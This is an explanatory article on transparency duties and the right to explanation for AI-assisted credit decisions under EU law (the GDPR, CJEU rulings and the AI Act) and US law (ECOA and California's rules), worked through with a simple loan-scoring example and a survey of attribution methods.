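# Transparency and the right to explanation for AI systems: what the law requires and what explanation methods can deliver

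## What is to be explained, to whom, and by which methods

A right to explanation is a person's legal entitlement to learn why a particular automated or AI-assisted decision about them came out as it did. It is part of transparency law for automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or supplies scores or recommendations on which those decisions are based. The idea goes back to the 1970s and the first automated scoring of consumer credit. Lenders now use such software on companies as well as consumers. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

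A bank may refuse someone a loan because a model scored them too low. According to the European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that person needs to find out whether the decision was justified, whether it rested on an error or discrimination, and how to challenge it. Most applicants presumably also want to know how to get the loan next time.

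The lender, which may have bought the model from another company, needs to know whether it can rely on the score, including how accurate it is, for which customers, and when it goes wrong. A regulator is less interested in one applicant than in patterns across thousands, such as whether the model gives an ethnic group lower scores through a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. The US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

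An author who never applied for a loan may still have a stake in the same bank's software. Suppose the bank drafts its memos with a language model whose developer trained it on a huge collection of text that included the author's book. The author wants to know whether the book was in the collection, how much it contributed to what the model can do, and whether the model has memorised passages, that is, stored them so that someone can extract them. Even a good explanation of the loan decision would not answer these questions.

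### A loan decision small enough to check by hand

Suppose the bank scores applicants like this, and approves anyone who reaches 50:

Score = 50 + (income in thousands − 40) − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

The applicant has an income of 38 thousand, one missed payment and three years at the current address. Income takes off 2 points, the missed payment takes off 10 and the three years add 6, so the score is 50 − 2 − 10 + 6 = 44. This is six points short, so the bank refuses the application.

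Real scoring models are rarely this simple. The formula adds up only three inputs, and a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 10 points, so no special method is needed to see how it produced a score. That makes it a useful test case, because anyone can compare the reasons given in a refusal letter, or the output of an explanation method, with what the formula did. Whether 10 points is a fair deduction for a missed payment is a separate question that can't be answered from the formula alone.

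### Four duties that go by the name of transparency

The least demanding duty is notice, which means telling people that a system is being used on them. A single sentence would be enough for the loan applicant. The EU AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, places this duty on the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system) when the system is high-risk. High-risk systems are those used for the purposes the Act regulates most strictly, such as credit scoring. A different notice rule covers people who deal with an AI system directly, such as a chatbot, and the European Commission says it applies from 2 August 2026. A bank could label its chatbot correctly and still leave applicants unaware of the model that scores them. Notice doesn't give applicants the reasons for a decision, but they are unlikely to ask for reasons if they don't know the model exists.

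A general account of how the system works is the same for every applicant. In the example, it would include the formula, the pass mark and figures on how often the score is wrong. Under the AI Act, the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must give this account to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the contents, including accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. This requirement does not extend to applicants, so a lender can have a thorough description of its model while the people it refuses have none.

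Strictly, a right to explanation concerns the reasons for one decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give them specific reasons in an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of the rule, and its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The notice in the loan example could therefore accurately read "missed payments; income" without telling the applicant that the missed payment counted five times as heavily against them as the income, or that six more points would have been enough.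 The EU's version, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, requires the deployer to explain both the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in reaching it.

Documentation for authorities is the most detailed of the four, and the applicant normally never sees it. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, a provider must document a high-risk system's general logic, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the source of its training data, and tests for potentially discriminatory impacts, among other things. For the loan formula, a regulator would use this documentation to find out how the 10 points for a missed payment were chosen and whether approval rates differ between groups. A refusal letter could not usefully show whether approval rates differ, because that requires comparing many applicants. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems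 of this kind, including documentation, apply only from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* attributes that date to an amending law.

Legislators don't always keep these duties apart. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant who sees the figures 38, 1 and 3 can object that the missed payment never happened, and for some people seeing the data will be more valuable than any other disclosure. But the data don't give the reasons for the denial, because the three figures alone don't show which one led to it.

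In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) note that, outside areas such as public administration, people usually have no right to an explanation of a human decision. They argue that automated decisions call for one because the systems work from statistical correlations in ways the people affected cannot follow, so those people lack what they need to contest the result. They would limit the right to decisions with significant and harmful effects. They also acknowledge that even a clear, complete and truthful explanation does not in itself prevent discrimination. It helps indirectly, by giving people grounds for a challenge and by pushing developers to build systems that someone can explain.

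US credit law draws the line in a different place from Dirutigliano and Baldini. Even when a loan officer decides by personal judgement, the CFPB commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed. The case for giving reasons in credit has therefore never depended on computers, but a lender that uses a complex model may not have reasons readily available.

### Why a trained model does not read as reasons

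A model of this sort is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer starts with more or less arbitrary values and runs the formula on past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. A computer measures how far off the predictions are, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting parameters predict the past cases well, but no one writes down a reason at any stage.

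In a formula as small as the loan score, the numbers can be read as reasons. The 10 next to "missed payments" shows how much missed payments affect the score. The parameters of a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, cannot be read this way. The network might first compute a hundred values, each a weighted mixture of income, missed payments and years at address. It sets the negative values to zero, mixes the rest into a hundred new values, and repeats these steps until it produces one score. A parameter in the middle of the network, say 0.37, multiplies a mixture of mixtures, so it belongs neither to income nor to missed payments. Its effect also varies between applicants, because a value that the network sets to zero for one may be large for another. The same missed payment might lower one applicant's score by 10 points and leave another's unchanged. A bank could therefore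 disclose every parameter without helping the applicant understand the score.

Dirutigliano and Baldini use the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three kinds of opacity. Opacity can be deliberate, because a company keeps its system secret; it can come from the reader's lack of technical training; or it can be intrinsic, because the system is too complex for anyone to understand. A court can order a company to open its files, and an expert can explain code to a layperson, but neither remedy does much about intrinsic opacity, which varies with the type of model. The legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer, whom they quote, points out that a reader can follow a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions that some loan programs use, from the first question to the outcome. With a neural network, that may be impossible even for someone with complete information about its operations. Wischmeyer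 adds that people can still study a network from outside by gathering data and testing hypotheses, as scientists do with opaque things in general.

Even readable models can use inputs that are hard to justify, because training finds inputs that correlate with an outcome, whether or not they cause it. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention a finding that dog owners tend to be worse credit risks. If a model used that correlation, a lender could truthfully report that it had marked an applicant down for owning a dog, and the applicant could reasonably reply that this was no reason at all. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. An accurate report of what a model used differs from a good justification for using it, and a law that requires the report does not necessarily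 require the justification too.

### Tracing an output to inputs, training data or internal parts

When people cannot read a model directly, they have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the fact. Many post-hoc methods are attribution methods, which divide the credit or blame for one output among a set of candidates. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what the candidates are.

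Feature attribution scores each input, such as an income figure, a word in a text or a pixel in an image, by how much it raised or lowered the output. For the loan applicant, the obvious scores are −2 for income, −10 for the missed payment and +6 for the three years at the address. These scores depend on a baseline, the reference case or population with which the method compares the person. Here the baseline is someone with an income of 40 thousand, no missed payments and no time at the address, whose total score would be 50. If the baseline were instead someone who had lived at one address for six years, the applicant's three years would score −6. Both figures are correct, but a refusal letter based on the second baseline might list length of residence as a reason, while one based on the first would not.

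Data attribution scores the training examples. If the bank had fitted its formula to the records of past borrowers, data attribution would trace the applicant's 44 back to particular old loans, perhaps to people who missed a payment and later defaulted. The simplest way to do this is to delete one borrower from the records, train the model again and see how far the 44 moves. Doing that for every example in a large training set would take far too much computation, so much of the research consists of approximations that need less. This kind of attribution is relevant to the author's book, but it addresses only part of the author's problem. A developer with decent records can determine whether the book was in the training set without any attribution method.

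Component attribution scores the parts inside the model. A part may be a neuron (one of the intermediate values described above), a whole layer of neurons, or an attention head, a unit in a language model that carries information from one word to another. Researchers disable or alter a part while the model runs, then measure the change in the output. The loan formula's only parts are its three terms, so component attribution would return the same −2, −10 and +6 as feature attribution. In a neural network the results can differ. Zhang and colleagues give a case that matters for discrimination law: the feature scores for a prediction may show no reliance on a sensitive input, while examining the components reveals a group of neurons that encode a biased pattern.

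They mainly argue that the three families of methods share the same few techniques, such as removing something and measuring the effect, even though they grew up in separate research communities. In a single paragraph near the end, they also argue that attribution can help organisations meet transparency rules and the right to explanation. In their view, feature attribution would identify discriminatory input patterns, data attribution would trace copyright infringements, and component attribution would locate the parts of a model that need adjusting. They propose this as a direction for research. Whether the methods are accurate enough for a lender, a court or a refused applicant to rely on is a separate question.

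### Where the disagreements lie

Zhang and colleagues' proposal is one of four main views on how to meet the legal demands, and it is the most optimistic about attribution. People who favour counterfactual explanations would tell the applicant what change would have reversed the decision. For example, without the missed payment the score would have been 54, and the bank would have lent the money. A more sceptical camp thinks after-the-fact explanation is the wrong tool for consequential decisions, and wants lenders and employers either to use models that people can read, like the loan formula, or to state and defend a justification of their own. Others put less weight on explanations to individuals and would rather have regulators inspect whole systems. The views differ on whether explanations are faithful (meaning that they describe what the model actually did), whether recipients can understand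 and use them, whether they can expose discrimination, and whether data attribution can settle copyright disputes. A person can hold more than one of these views, for instance by insisting on readable models for credit while accepting feature attributions where less is at stake.

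## What European Union law requires

Someone in the EU who fails an automated credit check can use two laws to seek the reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. The AI Act is newer and narrower, and its Article 86 explicitly grants a right to explanation. No binding article of the GDPR explicitly grants this right, and lawyers argued for more than eight years over whether the regulation implied it.

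### The GDPR's articles and recital 71

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, treats this as a general ban with three exceptions. A controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data, may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation allows it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Wendehorst and Dorffner think automated credit checks in Austria probably fall under the exception for legislation. The controller must still protect the person, at least by letting them have a human step in, give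 their view and contest the decision.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 each require a controller that makes automated decisions of this kind to disclose that it does so and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else. Article 15 applies when the person asks, which may well be after the decision.

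The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and they help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties. Recital 71 and Article 22(3) both list human intervention, a chance to comment and a chance to contest the decision as safeguards for automated decisions, but only the recital adds that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. The recital alone therefore does not give the loan applicant with 44 points a right to the explanation they wanted.

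### The academic dispute

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman circulated a paper on the coming General Data Protection Regulation and its "right to explanation". They took this to mean that a person could ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision. They were more interested in the consequences for machine learning than in the regulation's wording. They supposed that an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction.

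Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. They distinguished an account of how a system works in general from the reasons for a particular decision, and information given before a decision from information given afterwards. Only recital 71, which is not binding, clearly provided for reasons after a particular decision. The European Parliament had wanted an explanation in the binding text, and Wachter and her colleagues thought its omission from the final version looked deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 normally apply before a decision is made, so "the logic involved" has to mean the system's general workings there. Article 15 uses the same phrase, so they concluded that it requires no more. On this reading, a loan applicant could learn that the bank scores income, missed payments and years at address, but would have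 no right to learn which of them led to the rejection.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person who receives it do something they want to do, such as contest the decision. They also doubted that a general account of a system differs so much from an explanation of an individual decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with a full description of it and their own data can work out their own result. The applicant can do this with the loan formula by entering 38, 1 and 3 to get 44. A full description is much less helpful with a neural network, because an applicant who ran the network would get the same score without learning the reasons for it.

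An earlier case about the Austrian postal service, *Österreichische Post*, also weakened the argument from repeated wording. As Radtke points out in *Right to explanation*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in that case that Article 15, unlike Articles 13 and 14, creates a genuine right of access. The case concerned the recipients of personal data, not algorithms, but Radtke's reasoning carries over well enough. A request under Article 15 would be pointless if it only produced the general information that the person should already have had, and a controller can be more specific once there is a decision to explain.

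### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Even a generous reading of Article 15 was of little use if no automated decision had been made, and credit agencies had a good argument that they never made one. SCHUFA, a German agency, had scored a person whose loan application a bank then refused. Asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank, which had made the decision, could not have explained it.

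The Court rejected it in December 2023, in case C-634/21. As Wendehorst and Dorffner summarise the ruling, Article 22 applies when an agency automatically calculates the probability that someone will meet future payment obligations, and a third party's decision to enter into, carry out or end a contract depends on that figure to a decisive degree. If the bank in the loan example had bought its score of 44 from an agency and turned away everyone below 50, the agency's calculation would count as the automated decision, even if a bank employee signed the letter. The applicant could then send the Article 15 request to the agency.

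Before *SCHUFA*, regulators already required that a human in the process have the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. But Wendehorst and Dorffner note that, on a widespread view, Article 22 no longer applied once the process ensured that a human looked at each case, so automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever the machine suggests, hardly counted. *SCHUFA* changed the test to how much the outcome depends on the score, though it is unclear how much dependence is enough. Article 22 presumably applies if a loan officer overrules one low score in a hundred, but it may not if the officer overrules a third of them.

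### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

The second case, C-203/22, began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a phone contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's score was nevertheless good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a comment on a consumer-law blog. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company answered in part and withheld the rest under an Austrian provision that excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Vienna Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice what Article 15 required.

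The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The wording of the GDPR didn't settle the question, because some language versions emphasise how the logic functions and others the relevance of the information. The Court relied more on the provision's purpose. Article 22(3) lets people contest a decision, and they can't do that effectively without knowing how it was reached. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument in 2017. The Court found the right in Article 15, although Wachter and her co-authors were correct that the drafters had left an explicit right out of the articles.

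A controller can't comply by handing over the algorithm, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A bank therefore can't meet its obligation by disclosing every parameter of its neural network. The ruling also means that applicants have no automatic right to the formula.

Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes closest to describing an acceptable answer, which is to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The loan applicant might learn that they would have scored 54 points without the missed payment, or exactly 50 with either an income of 44 thousand or six years at their address.

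Commentators disagree about how much this paragraph demands. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents counterfactual information as part of what the controller must explain. Radtke writes that Article 15 "may require" it, while Inside Privacy writes that it may be enough. Inside Privacy's reading is closest to the judgment, under which the Vienna court could find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. So a lender that gives some other intelligible explanation has not obviously broken the law. There is good authority for supplying counterfactuals, at least for profiling of the kind in this case, although Radtke warns that the paragraph arose from unusual facts, in which a high and possibly incorrect score led to a refusal.

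### Trade secrets, and a "pyrrhic victory"

Dun & Bradstreet lost on the Austrian provision because a member state may not decide in advance that trade secrets override the right of access. EU law requires the two interests to be weighed in each case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. According to Radtke, national courts must also consider partial disclosure and safeguards such as closed proceedings, where the judge sees the algorithm but the other party does not.

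Paragraph 62 may not protect secrets as well as it seems to. If the bank gave the three counterfactuals above, along with the scores, an applicant could work out all three weights in the formula by hand. Three counterfactuals would reveal far less about a complex model. But the more useful a set of counterfactuals is, the more a competitor can learn from it, and lenders will probably raise this point.

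*Dun & Bradstreet*, a commentary from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, describes the ruling as a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions. They won a right to understandable explanations, but the Court ruled out in-depth technical disclosure and added a burdensome balancing procedure, which makes it harder for individuals to assess a system independently. How much this matters depends on what the person wants to contest. An applicant marked down for a missed payment that never happened needs to know that it counted, and the explanation the Court describes should be enough for that. An applicant who suspects that the bank never applied its stated formula, or that ten points is far too many for one missed payment, would need evidence about the model and could spend years getting it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* gives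 a more hopeful assessment, calling the duty to show the material to an authority a first step after decades in which people could see the data in their credit reports but not how agencies weighted it.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act spreads its duties along a chain that runs from the provider through the deployer to the affected person. Article 53, on general-purpose models and their training data, concerns the author from the loan example more than the applicant. For high-risk systems, these are the provisions that bear on explanation:

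| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities, and the bodies that certify systems | Technical documentation, ready before the system goes on the market and up to date afterwards |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use, and a design that lets the deployer interpret the output |
| Article 14 | Provider, by design | The deployer's human overseers | A system whose limits they can understand and whose output they can interpret correctly |
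| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Anyone about whom the system makes or helps make a decision | Notice that they are subject to the system |
| Article 86 | Deployer | People whom the decision significantly and adversely affects | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Under Article 11, as reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 11* page, the documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities the information they need to check. Annex IV, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the provider to state what it designed the system to optimise, how relevant the different parameters are, and which trade-offs it made. For the loan formula, that would include whether the bank had tuned the score to minimise defaults or to maximise profit, which an applicant could not learn from a refusal letter. Smaller companies may use a simplified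 form.

Article 13, as given on the European Commission's page, requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The provider must also describe the system's ability to supply information that explains the output, but only "where applicable". A provider can apparently sell a credit model with no built-in explanation function, so long as the deployer can interpret the score in some other way. Article 86 does not limit the deployer's duty to explain in the same way. A bank that buys an opaque model therefore takes on that duty without any guarantee that its supplier can help, and would do well to cover such help in the purchase contract.

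The human oversight rules partly require that the system be explained to the deployer's own staff. Under Article 14, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, though banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law instead. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a rejected job applicant who waits seven months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log and must reconstruct the explanation without it.

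### How Article 86 differs from the GDPR

The European Parliament added Article 86 to the AI Act in 2023, at least indirectly because of an earlier opinion Wendehorst wrote for the same Austrian ministry. Neither the Commission's draft nor the position of the member states' governments had anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the only individual right in the strict sense that the Act gives to affected people. Most of the Act reads like product safety law, and they agree with critics who think the article would be better placed with the deployer's other duties in Article 26.

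Article 86 of the AI Act differs from the GDPR mainly in how much human involvement it allows. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. Recital 171 of the AI Act narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 44, studies the applicant's payslips and then refuses the loan. If the score didn't settle the matter, the GDPR right may be unavailable, but Article 86 may still apply. More serious human oversight therefore weakens the applicant's claim under the GDPR, so Article 86 matters most where banks review decisions properly.

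Scholars dispute whether many such cases exist. Radtke sees no significant difference in scope between the two laws. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that *SCHUFA* removed much of the need for a separate right, but argue that legislators can't have meant to pass an article that adds nothing. They would apply the article to any use of a system that by its nature can materially influence the outcome. Their reading fits the text better, since "on the basis of" is looser than "solely", though the word "mainly" in the recital counts against applying the article so broadly.

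Article 86 is the narrower right in other respects. It applies only to high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes hiring, exam grading, public benefits, life and health insurance, and the creditworthiness of natural persons. The right therefore doesn't cover a company that a bank's AI turns down for credit. It also doesn't cover a person whose application the bank blocks because a fraud detection system flagged it, since the credit entry in Annex III exempts those systems. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most scholars infer that someone who got what they asked for has no claim.

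A provider can also take a system off the high-risk list by its own assessment. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, lists the four grounds in Article 6(3), which include performing only a narrow procedural task and doing preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, which should keep ordinary credit scoring on the list. Providers of other tools have an obvious incentive to claim it. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a provider's valid exemption also removes the right to an explanation under Article 86, but that a deployer of a high-risk system can't avoid that right by claiming to have used the system only in a minor role, because deployers could then undermine the right whenever they liked.

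Under Article 86(3), the right exists only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR provides a good deal of it. Radtke thinks Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure, including how several systems worked together, which could help someone bring a product liability claim. A commentary published by AlgoSoc likewise describes the new right as lingering in the shadow of the GDPR's. In an ordinary automated refusal, the applicant would therefore rely on the GDPR for the reasons and on the AI Act for the system's role in the process. The two requests may go to different companies, because after *SCHUFA* a credit agency can owe the GDPR explanation, while Article 86 applies to a deployer that takes the decision. If the agency runs the AI and the bank decides, it isn't clear that either is such a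 deployer.

An explanation is also more useful when another law restricts the decision. The AI Act has few rules on what a lender may decide. Austria's new consumer credit law, which implements a 2023 EU directive, is more specific. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, lenders may not use sensitive data such as health records to assess a borrower, and the information should not come from social networks. An applicant who learns that the bank looked at their social media could take that to a lawyer. If the bank gives no explanation, the applicant could in principle claim damages, but the loss would mainly be a reduced chance of challenging the refusal, which is hard to value in money.

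### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 113 of the AI Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with exceptions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of those exceptions a few days before that date. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26, now apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended Article 113 doesn't mention it.

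Read literally, this means Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) supports the premise, noting that the amending law leaves the general date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. The stated reasons for the delay also support this reading. Recital 40 of the amending law attributes the delay to missing technical standards and late national authorities, and refers specifically to the obligations in Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 depends less on such standards, since a bank can tell someone why it refused them without one.

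Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the delayed Section 1. A bank that received a request for an explanation today could reasonably reply that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reasonably answer that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that credit scoring is on that list whatever the status of Article 6.

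The timing of the related duties supports the bank's position. Until December 2027, the bank does not have to tell applicants under Article 26(11) that it uses a high-risk system, and its supplier does not have to give it the information required by Article 13. Legislators probably overlooked this gap, since they would have had little reason to start the right to explanation sixteen months before the notice and instructions that make it workable.

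An applicant who won this argument might still lose on Article 111(2). As amended, it applies the regulation to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III's date of application only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Operators include deployers, and the provision refers to the whole regulation, so the exemption seems to cover Article 86. Any credit model in use now was on the market before that date, which is in December 2027. Recital 39 extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model, which would let a bank install an old design in 2029 and owe no explanation under the AI Act. Lenders routinely retrain models on new data, so it will matter a great deal whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

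The Commission's public guidance doesn't settle when Article 86 starts to apply. Its page on the article gives the amended text but no date. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* give 2 December 2027 as the start of "obligations" for Annex III systems and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, but don't mention Article 86. They also give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, which doesn't match the amended Article 111. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a 2025 consumer manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium, stated that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, but it predates the amendment. A national court will probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice, which may not answer until after December 2027. For now, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 without also invoking the GDPR right, which doesn't depend on any of these dates.

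### The proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a second omnibus law, on data, privacy and cybersecurity, alongside the one on AI. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which controllers may automate decisions, and make clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier for lenders and phone companies to use the contract exception.

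The draft had not become law when Kowalski reported on it on 13 August 2026. The European Parliament was still considering it, a committee decision was pending, and amendments published in late July suggested that the institutions would negotiate further. The security consultancy usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page lists an agreement as expected in the first half of 2027. If the Commission's draft were adopted unchanged, most of it would take effect three days after publication, giving controllers far less time to adapt than the AI Act has given them.

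## What the United States and other countries require

US lenders had to explain credit refusals long before anyone wrote about a right to explanation. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, largely to make the Act's ban on lending discrimination work. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the courts' reasoning that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. Congress also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to spot decisions based on wrong information.

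### What a US refusal letter must contain

Regulation B, which implements the act, applies when a lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a limit. Once a lender has a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Unlike Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation B also protects companies that apply for credit, with looser rules for larger ones.

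A lender could not lawfully send the loan applicant with 44 points a letter whose only reason was a score below 50. Regulation B expressly rules out failure to reach a qualifying score as a reason, along with references to the lender's internal policies. The letter has to name the factors behind the score, including every factor that was a principal reason.

The CFPB commentary accepts two methods for choosing those factors. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who narrowly passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants, so the factors listed in the letter may depend on which method the lender uses.

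Suppose people who just pass average an income of 36 thousand, 0.3 missed payments and four years at their address. Under the formula, they score −4, −3 and +8 points. The refused applicant, with −2, −10 and +6, is seven points behind them on missed payments, two behind on years at the address, and two ahead on income. Now suppose all applicants average 50 thousand, 0.5 missed payments and two and a half years, for scores of +10, −5 and +5. Compared with that group, the refused applicant is twelve points behind on income, five behind on missed payments, and one ahead on years at the address.

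For the same applicant and the same formula, one lender would therefore write "missed payments; length of residence" and another "income; missed payments", and both letters would comply. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of these two methods. Because the two can differ this much, that gives lenders a lot of discretion.

Human involvement doesn't remove the duty to give reasons, whereas it can under Article 22 of the GDPR. It only affects where the reasons come from. If the applicant fails the scoring, the reasons come from the score. If the applicant passes but an officer then refuses them, they come from the officer's review, and if a borderline score goes to an officer, they come from both.

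The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relies on a credit score from a credit reporting agency to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the agency's score, while ECOA requires reasons for the lender's decision, so the CFPB does not let lenders use either list in place of the other. For example, a bank might refuse someone with a decent credit score because its own policy excludes anyone with a recent missed payment, which might not be among the score's key factors. The FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers who use consumer reports.

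### The CFPB's two circulars on complex models

The CFPB's 2022 circular addressed lenders whose models were so complex that they couldn't accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB said these lenders still had to give the reasons and could not use a model that prevented them from doing so. They also could not use their lack of understanding of their own model as a defence.

In a footnote, the CFPB addressed whether a lender could run a post-hoc explanation method on its model and copy the results into the letter. It wrote that such methods approximate the model and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB didn't ban these methods, but it required lenders to show that they were accurate and gave no test for doing so.

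In a second circular, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following April, the CFPB (2024) addressed how specific the reasons must be. Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but the CFPB said they could not tick the closest item if it wasn't the actual reason. If a model marks someone down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't specific enough, even if the lender sees the profession as a guide to future income. If it cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

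The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a group of 67 documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the agency's head, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not rely on the documents in the meantime.

The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars were policy statements that created none. They were based mostly on the act, Regulation B and the official commentary, all of which still require specific and accurate reasons. The rule against ticking the closest item on the form comes from the regulation's appendix. A lender that can't work out why its model produced a refusal is still in breach, and the applicant can still sue. But there is no longer an official statement that "purchasing history" is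 too vague or that lenders must validate a post-hoc explanation. A court could reach both conclusions without the CFPB's guidance, though lenders now have more room to argue against them.

### California: how the system processed your data

New rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*, written for the privacy profession's trade association.

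California's regulations under its consumer privacy act give people a right of access after a decision. If someone asks, the business must tell them what the system was for, "how the ADMT processed their information to generate the output", what the outcome was and how the business used the output. This comes closer to an explanation of the individual case than the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved". For the loan formula, a good answer would show the applicant the inputs, the output of 44 and how the inputs produced it. It is much less clear what would count as a good answer for a neural network.

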